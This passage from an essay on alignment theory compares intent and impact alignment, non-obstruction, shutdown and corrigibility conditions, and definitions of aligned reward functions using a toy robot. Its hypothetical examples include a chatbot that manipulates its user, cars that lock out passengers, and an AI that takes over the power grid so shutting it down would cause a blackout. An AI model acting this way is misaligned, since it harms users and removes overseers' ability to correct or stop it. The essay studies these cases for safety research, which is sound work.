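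We can also apply the test to the well-meaning robot with p = 0.9, before it has the option to ask. If Harm were going to start at the second step anyway, this robot would rather spend the first step in Help than in Windfall. It would then have no reason to grab, so by this test it does intend Harm.

So under the causal test, the robot that cares about people intends the state that hurts them, while the indifferent robot doesn't. This doesn't contradict Christiano's definition, because the test identifies which outcomes an agent is acting for, whereas his definition depends on whether the agent pursues them because it thinks people want them. Even if we could reliably check that a system doesn't intend any harmful outcome, that wouldn't establish that it is trying to help.

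### Neither kind of alignment implies the other

The well-meaning robot that chooses Grab is intent aligned but not impact aligned. The robot that maximises Proxy A at γ = 0.99 is impact aligned even though it isn't trying to help anybody.

Hubinger's definition would also count the second robot as intent aligned, but even on his definition a robot can have either kind of alignment without the other. Suppose a robot mistakenly believes that Careful leads to Harm and Grab leads to Help. If it maximises R_H, its objective is perfect, but it chooses Grab and causes Harm. If its objective is to hurt people as much as possible, it chooses Careful, and they are better off for having switched it on.

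Malicious robots that help by mistake are probably not worth planning for. As a system becomes more competent, it makes fewer mistakes of this kind, and its effects depend more on its aims. Good intentions therefore become better evidence of good effects.

### Which kind should designers aim for?

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah argued for intent alignment. He reads Christiano as splitting the problem into motivation (building a system that tries to do what we want) and competence (making it good at this). He thinks motivation is the urgent problem, because a system that tries to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction.

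He also values intent because it will hopefully carry over from one environment to another. If Windfall lasted 20 steps instead of one, then under Proxy A with γ = 0.99, Grab would return about 182 and Careful would still return 100. The robot that used to help people by coincidence would now harm them. A robot that knew what people wanted and was trying to provide it would still choose Careful. Impact alignment is a property of a policy in a particular environment, and designers rarely know in advance every environment in which their system will run.

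Turner agreed with much of this, including that a capable agent's impact will depend less on the environment if the agent is intent aligned, which is a good reason to want intent alignment. But he regards intent alignment, corrigibility and limits on side effects as different means to the same end. In his view, we ultimately care about our ability to get what we want, and we care about events only insofar as they change that ability. Shah replied that intent alignment should give us a system that makes our lives better, not just one that avoids making them worse, and Turner agreed that intent alignment is the stronger property.

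I think Turner and Shah are mostly answering different questions. Turner's criterion is the right one for judging how a deployment turned out, while Shah's argument is about what could give us confidence beforehand. Relying on intent is difficult because somebody has to establish it. Carey and Everitt prefer definitions based on behaviour, partly because one can test them without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that it maximises anything.

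Wei Dai raised a different objection to Shah's split. Some problems in the competence half seemed urgent to him, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. Shah answered that a well-motivated system would easily realise that it should help us work out our values, and that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until then. He was less optimistic about manipulation, but thought it a more distant problem. Dai asked how the system could tell which actions are high-impact before it knew what people valued.

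Dai's question seems hard to me. In the robot example, Careful, Grab and Stop are all irreversible, since the robot never leaves the state it ends up in. A rule against irreversible actions would therefore not help it choose. It would have to know which of the three permanent outcomes people would regret, and the mistaken robot gets this wrong.

### Problems with non-obstruction

Joe Collman argued that non-obstruction can require an AI to do things we would hate, even though it sounds like a modest demand. We might be tempted to require only non-obstruction if we can't be sure of a system's intentions.

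Turner assumed that without the AI, people could make reasonable progress towards many different goals. Collman thought it more likely that they would eventually build some other powerful optimiser and mistakenly point it at something too narrow, such as a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. In that case V_off, the value attainable without the AI, is extremely high for the eighties utopia, and a non-obstructive AI must not leave that goal below V_off. If reaching that value requires people to commit early, before they have thought carefully about what they want, the AI must protect the early commitment, even if a short delay would leave almost every other goal far better off. Any rule of this form ranks an outcome where one goal gains 1 and the rest gain nothing above one where that goal loses 1 and each of the others gains 10.

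The rule can also stop an AI from giving useful advice. Suppose goals P and Q look identical to us, and our current plan is ideal for Q but only 40% as good as it could be for P. The AI knows another plan that is 99% as good for Q and much better for P. We would want to hear about it, but if our goal is Q, telling us would slightly lower what we attain.

Collman and Turner agreed that a small margin would deal with the likely cases. If the AI only has to preserve, say, 98% of what people could attain for each goal, it can recommend the alternative plan. It can also let people think for a few thousand years before they commit to anything, which would probably reduce what they could attain by much less than 2%.

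A margin doesn't solve Collman's other problem, which concerns pol. Non-obstruction compares what people attain when they act according to pol(P). If we assume that people always pursue their goals well, an AI could pass the test by creating a world that is wonderful if nobody makes a mistake and disastrous otherwise. If we assume that people blunder, V_off reflects their blunders, and the hairstyle problem returns. Turner replied that he never meant non-obstruction as a rule for selecting policies. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which help people understand orbits but aren't a method for getting to the moon.

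Carey and Everitt made the idea precise for the special case of shutdown. Their agent acts, the human may then ask it to shut down, and the agent decides whether to comply. They use three conditions:

- The agent is *obedient* if it is certain to shut down when asked.
- It *ensures vigilance* if the human always asks for shutdown when continuing would be worse for them than stopping.
- It is *cautious* if shutting it down would leave the human no worse off than a neutral level of 0.

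An agent that meets all three is beneficial, meaning that the human's expected utility is at least 0. They also prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. This largely confirmed Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in response to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

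One example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really values, and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The user is well served because the chatbot shuts down whenever it should, but they never have any control over it. If their values change so that they simply want the chatbot to obey, their expected utility falls to −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down, even though the chatbot knew what they wanted.

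Their version of non-obstruction has a different baseline from Turner's. He compares switching the AI on with never switching it on, whereas they compare leaving it on with shutting it down after it has already acted. An AI could take over the electricity grid in such a way that shutting it down would cause a blackout. Continuing might then be better than shutdown for everyone, so the AI would be non-obstructive in their sense, even if people would have been better off if it had never been switched on. The caution condition rules this out, but it isn't part of non-obstruction.

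### Could an intent-aligned system erode human agency?

So far we have assumed that people's wants stay fixed while the AI tries to satisfy them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that this assumption is the main flaw in intent alignment. By "agency" they mean, roughly, having many worthwhile future goals to choose from and being able to achieve them. They model an intent-aligned system as choosing the action it expects the person to evaluate most highly, given the person's intention. They argue that such a system will tend to make people simpler and more predictable, because simple wants are easier to satisfy. People may not notice, because they can feel in control without being in control. In their simulations, where an AI's recommendations affected how a person valued the options, the person's goals changed drastically even when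 the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences.

These are simple simulations with the feedback built in, so they show that the effect can happen, but not how large it would be in practice. The model of intent alignment is also rather unfair to Christiano, because a system that looks for whatever people will approve of differs from one that tries to do what they want. If people want to keep their options open, a system that quietly closed them would fail by his definition.

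However, this defence only works if we can say *when* the person has to want it. Suppose the robot can persuade people to like Harm before choosing it, so that its value to them changes from −1 to +2. Harm is then terrible by their present wants but better than Careful by their later ones. "Trying to do what H wants" doesn't specify which wants count, and neither does an R_H that we assume is fixed.

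The remedy that Mitelut and colleagues propose is to add a separate term for agency to what the system maximises. In the version for one person, each goal i has a value f_i after the action, and the term is

U₁f₁ + U₂f₂ + …

where Uᵢ is 1 if goal i has not lost value, and some penalty factor ζᵢ if it has. They introduce the factor because, in a plain sum, large gains on some goals could justify the complete loss of others.

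As written, though, the penalty factor doesn't prevent this. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 11 and reduces the other to 0. The plain sum rises from 10 to 11. With the penalty factor, the new total is 11 + ζ₂ × 0, which is 11 whatever ζ₂ is, so the penalty disappears exactly when the loss is total. Applying the factor to the size of the fall would fix this, so the problem is with the formula rather than the idea. The more recent *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) goes further and makes human power the objective. It cautiously suggests that an AI that "softly" maximises a suitable measure of people's power may be safer than one that maximises their utility directly.

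### Why a reward function has no intent

The account of intent applies only to an agent with beliefs, aims and choices. A reward function has none of these, since it only assigns a number to each state.

Two robots could both maximise Proxy A at γ = 0.99. One does so because Proxy A is its best estimate of what people want, and it would drop Proxy A if it learned of a better estimate. The other only pursues the rewards Proxy A assigns and would ignore any correction. Both robots have the same reward function and choose Careful, but only the first is intent aligned, and we couldn't tell which robot we have by examining Proxy A.

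The reward function used in training also does not determine the agent's intent, as Turner's scenario of learned objectives illustrated. Christiano compares this to evolution, which optimised humans for reproductive fitness without making people try to maximise it.

Intent alignment is a property of agents. Impact alignment is also primarily a property of an agent's policy, but it extends more naturally to reward functions because a reward function and an environment together determine which policies are optimal. We can then score those policies' effects on people with R_H.

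## When does a reward function count as aligned with human interests?

A reward function and an environment together determine which policies are optimal, so we can call a reward function aligned if those policies turn out well for people. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a LessWrong post, Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2020) calls a reward function aligned if all of its Blackwell-optimal policies "are doing what we want". He took the idea from Hubinger, who had called a training objective aligned if every model that does as well as possible on it is at least trying to do what we want. Turner's definition also covers every optimal policy but doesn't require the policies to be trying to do what we want, so it concerns only impact alignment.

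"Doing what we want" is not yet mathematics. If we read it as an improvement on the baseline, the definition has four steps:

1. Fix the environment, including the starting state s₀ and the separate transition probabilities for a world without the agent.
2. Fix R_H and a discount factor γ_H for adding it up. These give people's return V_H(π) under any policy π, and their return V_H(∅) at the baseline.
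3. Find every policy that is Blackwell optimal for R.
4. Call R aligned if V_H(π) > V_H(∅) for every one of those policies.

Step 3 doesn't use R_H and step 4 doesn't use R, so R doesn't have to resemble R_H. In the robot example, only Careful beats the baseline, so R is aligned exactly when Careful is its only Blackwell-optimal policy. By the return formulas, this happens when R(Help) is greater than both R(Off) and R(Harm). If Help and Harm tie, Careful is still the only Blackwell-optimal policy as long as R(Help) is greater than R(Windfall). For example, a reward function with 3 for Help, 2 for Harm, −40 for Off and a million for Windfall is aligned. Proxy A is also aligned, but Proxy B isn't.

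### Why every optimal policy?

Suppose alignment required only that at least one optimal policy be good. The reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including Careful, so it would count as aligned in any environment where the agent can do some good.

Averaging over the tied policies doesn't fix this. A robot that picks one of its three choices at random gives people, on average,

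[1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) + 0] / 3 = 1/3

which is above the baseline of 0 whatever γ is. We would then be calling a reward function aligned although it contains no information about people and sends the robot to Harm a third of the time.

*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) handles ties as Turner does, but sets a higher standard. A robot with reward function R has "exact value alignment" if every policy that is optimal for R is also optimal for R_H. The reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a region with flat sides. The all-zero function and others that make both good and bad policies optimal lie on the boundary. Removing these functions leaves a smaller region in which the robot is certain to be aligned.

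Turner proves, roughly, that for almost all reward functions, average-optimal policies visit each state as often in the long run as Blackwell-optimal policies do. This suggests that exact ties between different long-run outcomes are rare among randomly drawn reward functions. But designers don't choose reward functions at random. They write functions with many zeros and leave things out, so ties may be more common in practice.

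A commenter argued that no objective can pass Hubinger's version. Any model that performs perfectly on an objective could have a twin that gives the same outputs but also does something terrible that the objective doesn't measure, and the twin would be optimal too. We can reproduce this by giving the robot another choice, Snoop, which leads to a state just like Help except that the robot also publishes everybody's medical records. R_H is −1 in that state, but Proxy A is 1 because the designer never thought of medical records. Under Proxy A, Snoop ties with Careful at every discount factor, so Proxy A is no longer aligned.

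That verdict seems right, since nothing in Proxy A would lead the robot to prefer Careful. The objection no longer holds if R can depend on everything that matters to people. A designer who can inspect the tied policies and choose which one to install could also reasonably accept a weaker requirement than "every".

### Better than the baseline, or merely no worse?

TurnTrout considers a reward function for which inaction is the only optimal policy, and calls it unaligned but not catastrophic. In our example, such a function could assign 1 to Off and 0 to everything else. The robot chooses Stop, and people get exactly the baseline. If we replaced > with ≥ in step 4, this function would pass the test, and we would have a definition of "harmless" similar to Turner's non-obstructive grade for policies.

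However, as a reader pointed out under the post, inaction could be catastrophic if this reward function were given to the system that protects the Earth from asteroids. The formal version handles this case correctly because its baseline is a world in which the new agent never arrives and the old system keeps working.

The verdicts depend heavily on the baseline. If people would lose 2 per step without the robot, then Grab, which gives them −1 per step in the long run, is an improvement, and Proxy B is aligned. If they would gain 1.5 per step without it, even R_H isn't aligned, because the best the robot can do for them is 1 per step. This verdict correctly implies that nobody should switch the robot on, though it sounds absurd to call R_H misaligned with itself.

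This second case can arise because a robot that is on but idle may still leave people worse off than no robot at all. Marklund and colleagues mention a different reference point, proposed by Vanessa Kosoy, which is how well an agent would do if it handed every decision to a human. With that reference point, both sides of the comparison include any harm from having the agent around.

### Which starting states?

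The definition compares returns from s₀ only. Requiring an improvement from every state would be too strict, because some states allow none. A robot that starts in Harm can't leave, so no policy does better than another there, and even R_H would fail the requirement.

One can also average over the possible starting states, as Marklund and colleagues do, because the designer may not know exactly what state the world is in. This average is lenient, since small gains from most starting states can outweigh large losses from a few. For example, a policy that gains people 1 per step from 99% of starting states and loses them 50 per step from the remaining 1% still has a positive average of 0.49 per step.

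It makes no difference whether we require the policies in step 3 to be Blackwell optimal from every state or just from s₀. A policy that is optimal from s₀ must be optimal in every state it can reach, since otherwise we could improve it there. In the states it can't reach, we can replace its actions with optimal ones without changing anything that happens from s₀.

### Whose patience?

Blackwell optimality removes the agent's discount factor from the definition, but γ_H is still there. In the original robot example it hardly matters.

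The value of γ_H does matter for Clumsy, which breaks something worth 5 and then helps forever. Suppose R is 2 at Breakage and 1 at Help, so that Clumsy is Blackwell optimal. People's return from Clumsy is 1/(1 − γ_H) − 5, so they lose about 1.7 at γ_H = 0.7 and gain 95 at γ_H = 0.99. R is aligned if γ_H is above 0.8 and misaligned if it is below.

We could avoid choosing γ_H by using the long-run average of R_H, as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* does, or by requiring an improvement at every γ_H close enough to 1. Either way, R counts as aligned, however bad the breakage is.

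Marklund and colleagues treat the discount factor, like R_H, as part of the designer's preferences. This seems the most natural choice for a designer thinking about their own life, but less natural when the consequences outlast everyone now alive. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises the question of how to discount the value of a clean environment. It also notes that reinforcement learning needs γ = 1 to satisfy anonymity, the principle that it shouldn't matter which generation receives a benefit.

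### Alignment according to a verifier

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* uses an alignment verifier that either accepts or rejects a fixed-length sequence of states, so the verifier takes the place of both R_H and the baseline. The paper calls R an (ε, δ)-aligned objective if every policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the maximum produces an acceptable sequence with probability at least 1 − δ. So δ allows for some bad luck, and ε allows for imperfect optimisation. When both are zero, every optimal policy must avoid catastrophe, which is how the paper interprets what earlier writers meant by alignment.

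The most useful addition is ε. Suppose the robot runs for 100 steps without discounting, and the verifier rejects any sequence that includes Harm. Under Proxy A, Careful earns 100 and Grab earns 10. A robot that grabs with probability q and is otherwise careful falls short of the maximum by 90q. With ε = 1, this shortfall is allowed if q is at most 1/90, so Proxy A is (1, δ)-aligned for any δ of at least 1/90, or about 1.1%.

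Under Proxy B, Careful earns 100 and Grab earns 99.99. With ε = 0, Proxy B passes, because a perfect optimiser chooses Careful. With ε = 1, it fails for every δ below 1, because a robot that always grabs is well within the tolerance.

Step 3 of the Blackwell-based definition has no such tolerance, and it isn't obvious how to add one. *Issues concerning realizability of Blackwell optimal policies in reinforcement learning* finds that in long-horizon problems, a nearly Blackwell-optimal policy may not even achieve the best long-run average reward. A reward function could therefore count as aligned because its Blackwell-optimal policies are good for people, even if policies that seem almost as good to the agent are terrible for them.

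A large enough penalty, c, for rejected sequences would repair Proxy B. Over 1,000 steps, Proxy B gives 1,000 for Careful and 1,008.99 for Grab, so any c above 8.99 makes Careful the best choice. For Proxy B to be (1, 0.01)-aligned, a robot that grabs more than 1% of the time must score more than 1 below Careful. This requires (c − 8.99) × 0.01 to be at least 1, so a penalty of 108.99 is enough.

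But this works only if the verifier can detect Harm. We could write such a verifier for the robot because its world has five states and we labelled one of them "Harm". *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* describes self-driving cars that earn reward for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. The passengers get out to see what is wrong, and the cars lock their doors, drive off and cruise the motorway without them. Anybody watching would reject this sequence, but the designer would have had to think of it, or of a rule that covers it, before writing the verifier.

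In the paper's other example, a chatbot earns reward for making people happy by gradually making them less intelligent. Even a person watching might accept this sequence. The penalty therefore replaces the problem of writing R with that of writing the verifier, which requires much the same knowledge of what people want. Writing the verifier may be slightly easier, since it only has to separate acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, without ranking the good ones. For the same reason, a verifier that only looks for catastrophes will accept a robot that does nothing.

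The paper rejects this definition as too broad. If self-driving cars work perfectly but professional drivers lose their jobs and unrest follows, the verifier rejects the result and the reward function counts as misaligned. By this standard, almost every technology is misaligned. The paper proposes judging the learner in a "buffered" environment instead, a simulation with its own, simpler set of states. If the learned policy is acceptable there, the learner is "non-strategic", and any harm in the real world counts as a side effect of technology or as misuse.

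The paper then proves that ordinary learning from a fixed set of data is non-strategic. The verifier sees only the data, and the learner's predictions don't change the data, so the verifier can't tell one learner from another. This makes the result close to true by definition, and it offers little reassurance when a recommendation system has kept a whole country awake watching television. The complaint behind the result is fair, though, and it applies equally to the Blackwell-based definition, under which a reward function's alignment depends on every consequence of the policies it favours, however indirect.

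### Distance from the best policy

The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best one, measured by R_H. Exact value alignment requires zero regret, and one can relax this by allowing regret up to some limit. To compare different environments, researchers often divide by the full range of possible returns:

normalised regret = (best return − return of π) / (best return − worst return)

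This value is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. For our robot at γ = 0.9, the best return is 10 and the worst is −9, so Careful scores 0, Stop scores 10/19 (about 0.53), and Grab scores 1. A limit of 0.5 would separate the beneficial policies from the others fairly well.

If the robot gets a new option that would gain people 100 per step, the best return rises to 1,000, even if the robot doesn't take it. Careful now scores 0.98, Stop 0.99 and Grab 1. Careful helps people as much as before, but its score is almost the same as Grab's. A low limit on regret can still be a useful guarantee, because a policy close enough to the best one will beat any baseline that leaves room for improvement.

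### How bad is catastrophic?

None of this distinguishes a broken vase from the end of civilisation, and Marklund and colleagues set out to provide a scale that does. They compare performance with four reference values:

- **Best-case value**, V⁺, is the highest return that any policy attains.
- **Worst-case value**, V⁻, is the lowest. A capable and malicious agent would achieve it.
- **Baseline value**, V^∅, is the return if nobody deploys the agent.
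- **Orthogonal value**, V^⊥, is the return of a sequence of states that is unrelated to what people want.

Performance below V^∅ is detrimental. They argue that the worst case is a poor guide to how detrimental it is, because people usually fear an agent that ruins things while pursuing some other goal, not one that hates us. People who cut down a rainforest do terrible harm to the animals in it, but less than if they had set out to torture them.

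To define "unrelated", Marklund and colleagues treat R_H as random, because a designer who hasn't yet written down their preferences is uncertain which function expresses them. The designer may also be uncertain about the starting state and the transition probabilities, and all four values are averages over this uncertainty. The orthogonal sequence is a random sequence of states that is statistically independent of R_H. Many distributions meet this condition, so the definition picks the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Without this second condition, we could choose a distribution that always produces a pleasant city. That distribution is independent of R_H, but its outcome is good according to nearly every version of R_H.

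For a number η between 0 and 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV^⊥ + (1 − η)V^∅

At η = 0, this means the agent performs no better than the baseline. At η = 1, the agent has eliminated the entire difference between the baseline and a world unrelated to human wishes.

They calculate both values for a grid of 48 by 48 squares. One randomly chosen square is the best state of the world and another is the worst. People have already brought the world near the best square, and without the agent it tends to move closer. The orthogonal value is 0, because every square looks equally good to a designer who doesn't yet know where the two squares are. At γ = 0.9 the baseline value is about 7.8, with about 4.1 from how good things already are and 3.7 from future improvement. An agent that left people with 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic. But an agent that froze the world in its present state would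 leave them with 4.1, which is 0.47-catastrophic, even though it destroys nothing that exists. Whether that is a flaw in the definition depends on how much one thinks people are owed the progress they would have made.

Their main illustration is the computer game Minecraft, in which players build things out of blocks. The example world has a billion cells, each of which can hold one of 440 kinds of block. A human player has spent a long time building a city there and would like an AI to help finish it. A Python program that makes every arrangement of blocks equally likely needs only about 12 symbols, apart from some standard lines that every program shares, but a world drawn from this distribution is rubble. Another program that short almost certainly couldn't produce a nice city, because it would have to describe the city's buildings and parks.

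The same argument explains why orthogonal value is well above the worst case. Suppose the player has a phobia of spiders, so the worst possible world is a city where every building looks like a giant spider. Twelve symbols aren't enough to describe that city either. The orthogonal world has no city, which is a catastrophe for a player who has spent years building one, but it is still much better for that player than the city of giant spiders.

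The argument is informal. It also depends on the programming language, because one could invent a language in which the player's ideal city is the simplest thing to describe. Marklund and colleagues regard such languages as pathological, and they leave open why very simple states are so rarely desirable in the languages people actually use.

They also explain why they rejected other candidates for the lower end of the scale. An agent that acts at random would barely change a Minecraft world but might wreck a more delicate one, so the meaning of its return depends on the environment. They originally used the return of a very competent agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences, but dropped this because its validity depended on what such an agent would actually do. With their present definition, one can try to prove or refute the claim that a competent agent with an unrelated goal would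 be catastrophic.

The new scale stops at orthogonal value, so an asteroid strike and an AI that deliberately torments people could easily both be 1-catastrophic. This doesn't resolve an earlier objection from Andrew Jacob Sauer, who argued in the comments on the TurnTrout post against calling both "catastrophes", since the asteroid at least ends all torture. Turner replied that a category can be useful even if some of its members are much worse than others.

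### The verdicts on Proxies A and B

The scale applies to performance, so to judge a reward function by it we have to score the policies that the function favours. If we pick one of the robot's four outcome states at random at every step, R_H averages (1 + 0 − 1 + 0)/4 = 0, which equals the baseline. The orthogonal value is no lower than the baseline because nobody in this world has built anything that the robot could destroy. We need a gap between the two to apply the scale, so we assume that a world unrelated to human wishes would be worth −5 per step.

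In the table, "patient" means γ = 0.999, which is above both proxies' thresholds, and people discount at the same rate as the robot.

| Definition | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Every Blackwell-optimal policy beats the baseline | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Every optimal policy at γ = 0.8 beats the baseline | Not aligned | Aligned |
| Every optimal policy at γ = 0.99 beats the baseline | Aligned | Aligned |
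| Exact value alignment, patient robot | Aligned | Not aligned |
| (0, 0)-aligned over 100 steps | Aligned | Aligned |
| (1, 0.02)-aligned over 100 steps | Aligned | Not aligned |
| Normalised regret, patient robot | 0 | 1 |
| Position between baseline and orthogonal value, patient robot | Better than baseline | Detrimental, 0.2-catastrophic |

The last two rows give very different measures of how bad Proxy B is. Grab is the worst thing this robot can do, so its regret is as high as possible, but it takes away only a fifth of what people have to lose. Marklund and colleagues mention a recent definition of catastrophe as performance equal to the worst case, and Grab is a complete catastrophe by that definition.

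The Blackwell-based definition and the (1, 0.02) test both reject Proxy B, but for different reasons. The Blackwell-based definition rejects it because of what a very patient robot would do, while the (1, 0.02) test rejects it because of what a slightly imperfect robot might do within 100 steps. The version of Proxy A with a billion for Windfall satisfies the Blackwell-based definition, but a 100-step test rejects it even with ε = 0.

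## For which human interests does an aligned reward function exist?

If the designer can write down R_H, an aligned reward function usually exists. Suppose people are patient enough that the Blackwell-optimal policies for R_H are also optimal at their own discount factor, γ_H. Then a robot that follows one of these policies does as well for people as any robot could. So if any policy beats the baseline, these policies do, and R_H is itself aligned.

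Impatient people can be an exception. Suppose that people want what Proxy A rewards, with γ_H = 0.8, and that the baseline is worth 8 to them in total. Careful gives them 5 and Grab gives them 10, so only Grab beats the baseline. A robot that is Blackwell-optimal for R_H chooses Careful, so R_H isn't aligned, but a reward function that gives 2 for Harm and 0 for everything else is aligned.

A set of human interests is alignable if at least one aligned reward function exists for it, given the environment and the kinds of reward function that the designer can write. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, one can make any deterministic, memoryless policy optimal by giving a reward of +1 for the action it would take in each state and −1 for any other action. No other behaviour is then optimal. By Blackwell's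 theorem, every reward function also has a Blackwell-optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. So when rewards can depend on both state and action, interests are alignable exactly when people would accept at least one deterministic, memoryless policy.

Some human interests have no aligned reward function. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, and people would accept a fair draw but would think it wrong for the robot to simply pick one. The expected reward of a coin flip is the average of the rewards for the two choices, so any reward function that makes the flip optimal also makes it optimal to pick either patient. The designer can solve this by tossing the coin outside the robot and including the result in the state, because "give the dose to whoever won the toss" is a deterministic policy.

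An aligned reward function always exists for interests that consist of an R_H and a baseline, because some deterministic policy is best under R_H. But the +1/−1 reward function has little practical use, since a designer who could write it would already know what the robot should do in every state. The question is harder when people want more than one acceptable behaviour, or when the designer can write only some reward functions.

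### Tasks that no reward function captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied when a reward function can capture everything that someone wants from an agent. A Markov reward function depends only on the latest step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. They consider three ways of specifying a task:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** The reward function must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse.
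- **An ordering of policies**, which may be partial. The policies' values from s₀ must follow this ordering.
- **An ordering of trajectories** of a fixed length. This can express a preference for reaching a goal safely within thirty steps over reaching it recklessly. The trajectories' returns must follow the ordering.

They prove that some tasks of each kind have no Markov reward function. A few of these tasks are uninteresting, such as one that accepts one policy and rejects another when the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. But others are ordinary tasks.

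Suppose a robot visits an elderly woman every morning and every evening. On each visit it can take her for a walk or read to her. She would like one of each per day, in either order. The state is just "morning" or "evening", and these alternate whatever the robot does. Let r be any reward function of the state and action, let M be the sum of the discount weights of all the mornings, and let E be the same sum for the evenings. M and E don't depend on the policy, so the values are:

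| Morning, evening | Value | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Walk, read | M·r(morning, walk) + E·r(evening, read) | Yes |
| Read, walk | M·r(morning, read) + E·r(evening, walk) | Yes |
| Walk, walk | M·r(morning, walk) + E·r(evening, walk) | No |
| Read, read | M·r(morning, read) + E·r(evening, read) | No |

The two acceptable policies have the same total value as the two unacceptable ones, because both totals are sums of the same four terms. If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, their total would be higher. So no reward function can separate the two pairs, at any discount factor, even if the acceptable policies don't have to be equally good.

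Abel and colleagues also give a more general reason for such failures. If a reward function makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal, you can turn any acceptable policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The woman's two schedules differ in both states, and changing the action in only one state gives an unacceptable schedule. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason.

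Abel and colleagues use linear programming to determine in polynomial time whether a reward function can capture a given task, and to find one if it can. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where each weight is the discounted number of times that the policy takes a particular action in a particular state. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another therefore gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and the program looks for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The method only works if rewards can take any value. If the designer has to choose them from a short list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

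They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

This need not matter for alignment under the Blackwell-based definition, which requires every optimal policy to be acceptable but not every acceptable policy to be optimal. The designer can give a reward of 1 for a walk in the morning, 1 for reading in the evening and 0 for anything else. The robot will then follow that schedule, and the woman will be happy.

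Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, explain why one might still want the whole ordering. Training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward function also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce. The reward function for the woman's robot ranks them badly. It gives 0 for reading and then walking, which she would like just as much, and M for two walks a day, so a robot that learned imperfectly could easily settle on two walks.

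### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

According to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a probability distribution over finite histories of what an agent observes and does. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

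- **Completeness.** Given any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a lottery between A and C is better than the same lottery between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

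Preferences that satisfy these axioms correspond to a utility u for each whole history. One could then define the reward for each step as the change in utility that it brings, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which removes this dependence. In terms of utility, it requires that for every step t and all prospects A and B,

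u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. In words, putting the same experience in front of two futures can weaken the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience, but it can't reverse the preference. They prove that a Markov reward function exists if and only if all five axioms hold. The discount factor in this theorem can vary from step to step, so the result covers discounted, average and episodic rewards.

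The woman's wishes violate the fifth axiom. After a morning walk she prefers an evening of reading, and after a morning of reading she prefers an evening walk. One of these mornings must reverse whatever preference she has between the two evenings taken alone, which would need a negative γ(t). The fifth axiom is about what the reward can depend on, so violating it doesn't make her irrational. The problem goes away if the evening state includes what the robot did that morning.

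Violations of the other axioms are harder to fix by enlarging the state. Completeness is doubtful if some values can't be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives happiness and justice as possible examples, and asks how one would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. A reward function can express indifference between two options, but not that they can't be compared. Continuity fails for anyone who thinks that no amount of convenience could justify even the smallest risk of death.

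Limits on risk can violate independence. Suppose people want as much benefit as possible, provided that the chance of a serious accident stays below 10%. A project has an expected benefit of 3 and a 15% chance of an accident, so they would rather do nothing. Now suppose they can toss a coin, doing nothing if it lands heads and carrying out the project if it lands tails. This plan has an expected benefit of 1.5 and a 7.5% chance of an accident, so they prefer it to doing nothing. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constraints on expected rewards can violate both independence and continuity. A defender of independence could answer that the limit is mistaken, because once the coin has landed tails, people face the original choice again and ought to refuse the project.

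Psychologists have found that people's choices often violate these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. This is fair, but applying the theorem to people then means assuming they have rational goals behind their inconsistent choices. Expressive power may not be the main reason researchers use rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) notes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with their computational advantages.

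### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

The axioms are hard to apply directly, so Skalse and Abate examine three common kinds of task and ask when a single Markov reward function can reproduce the whole ordering of policies.

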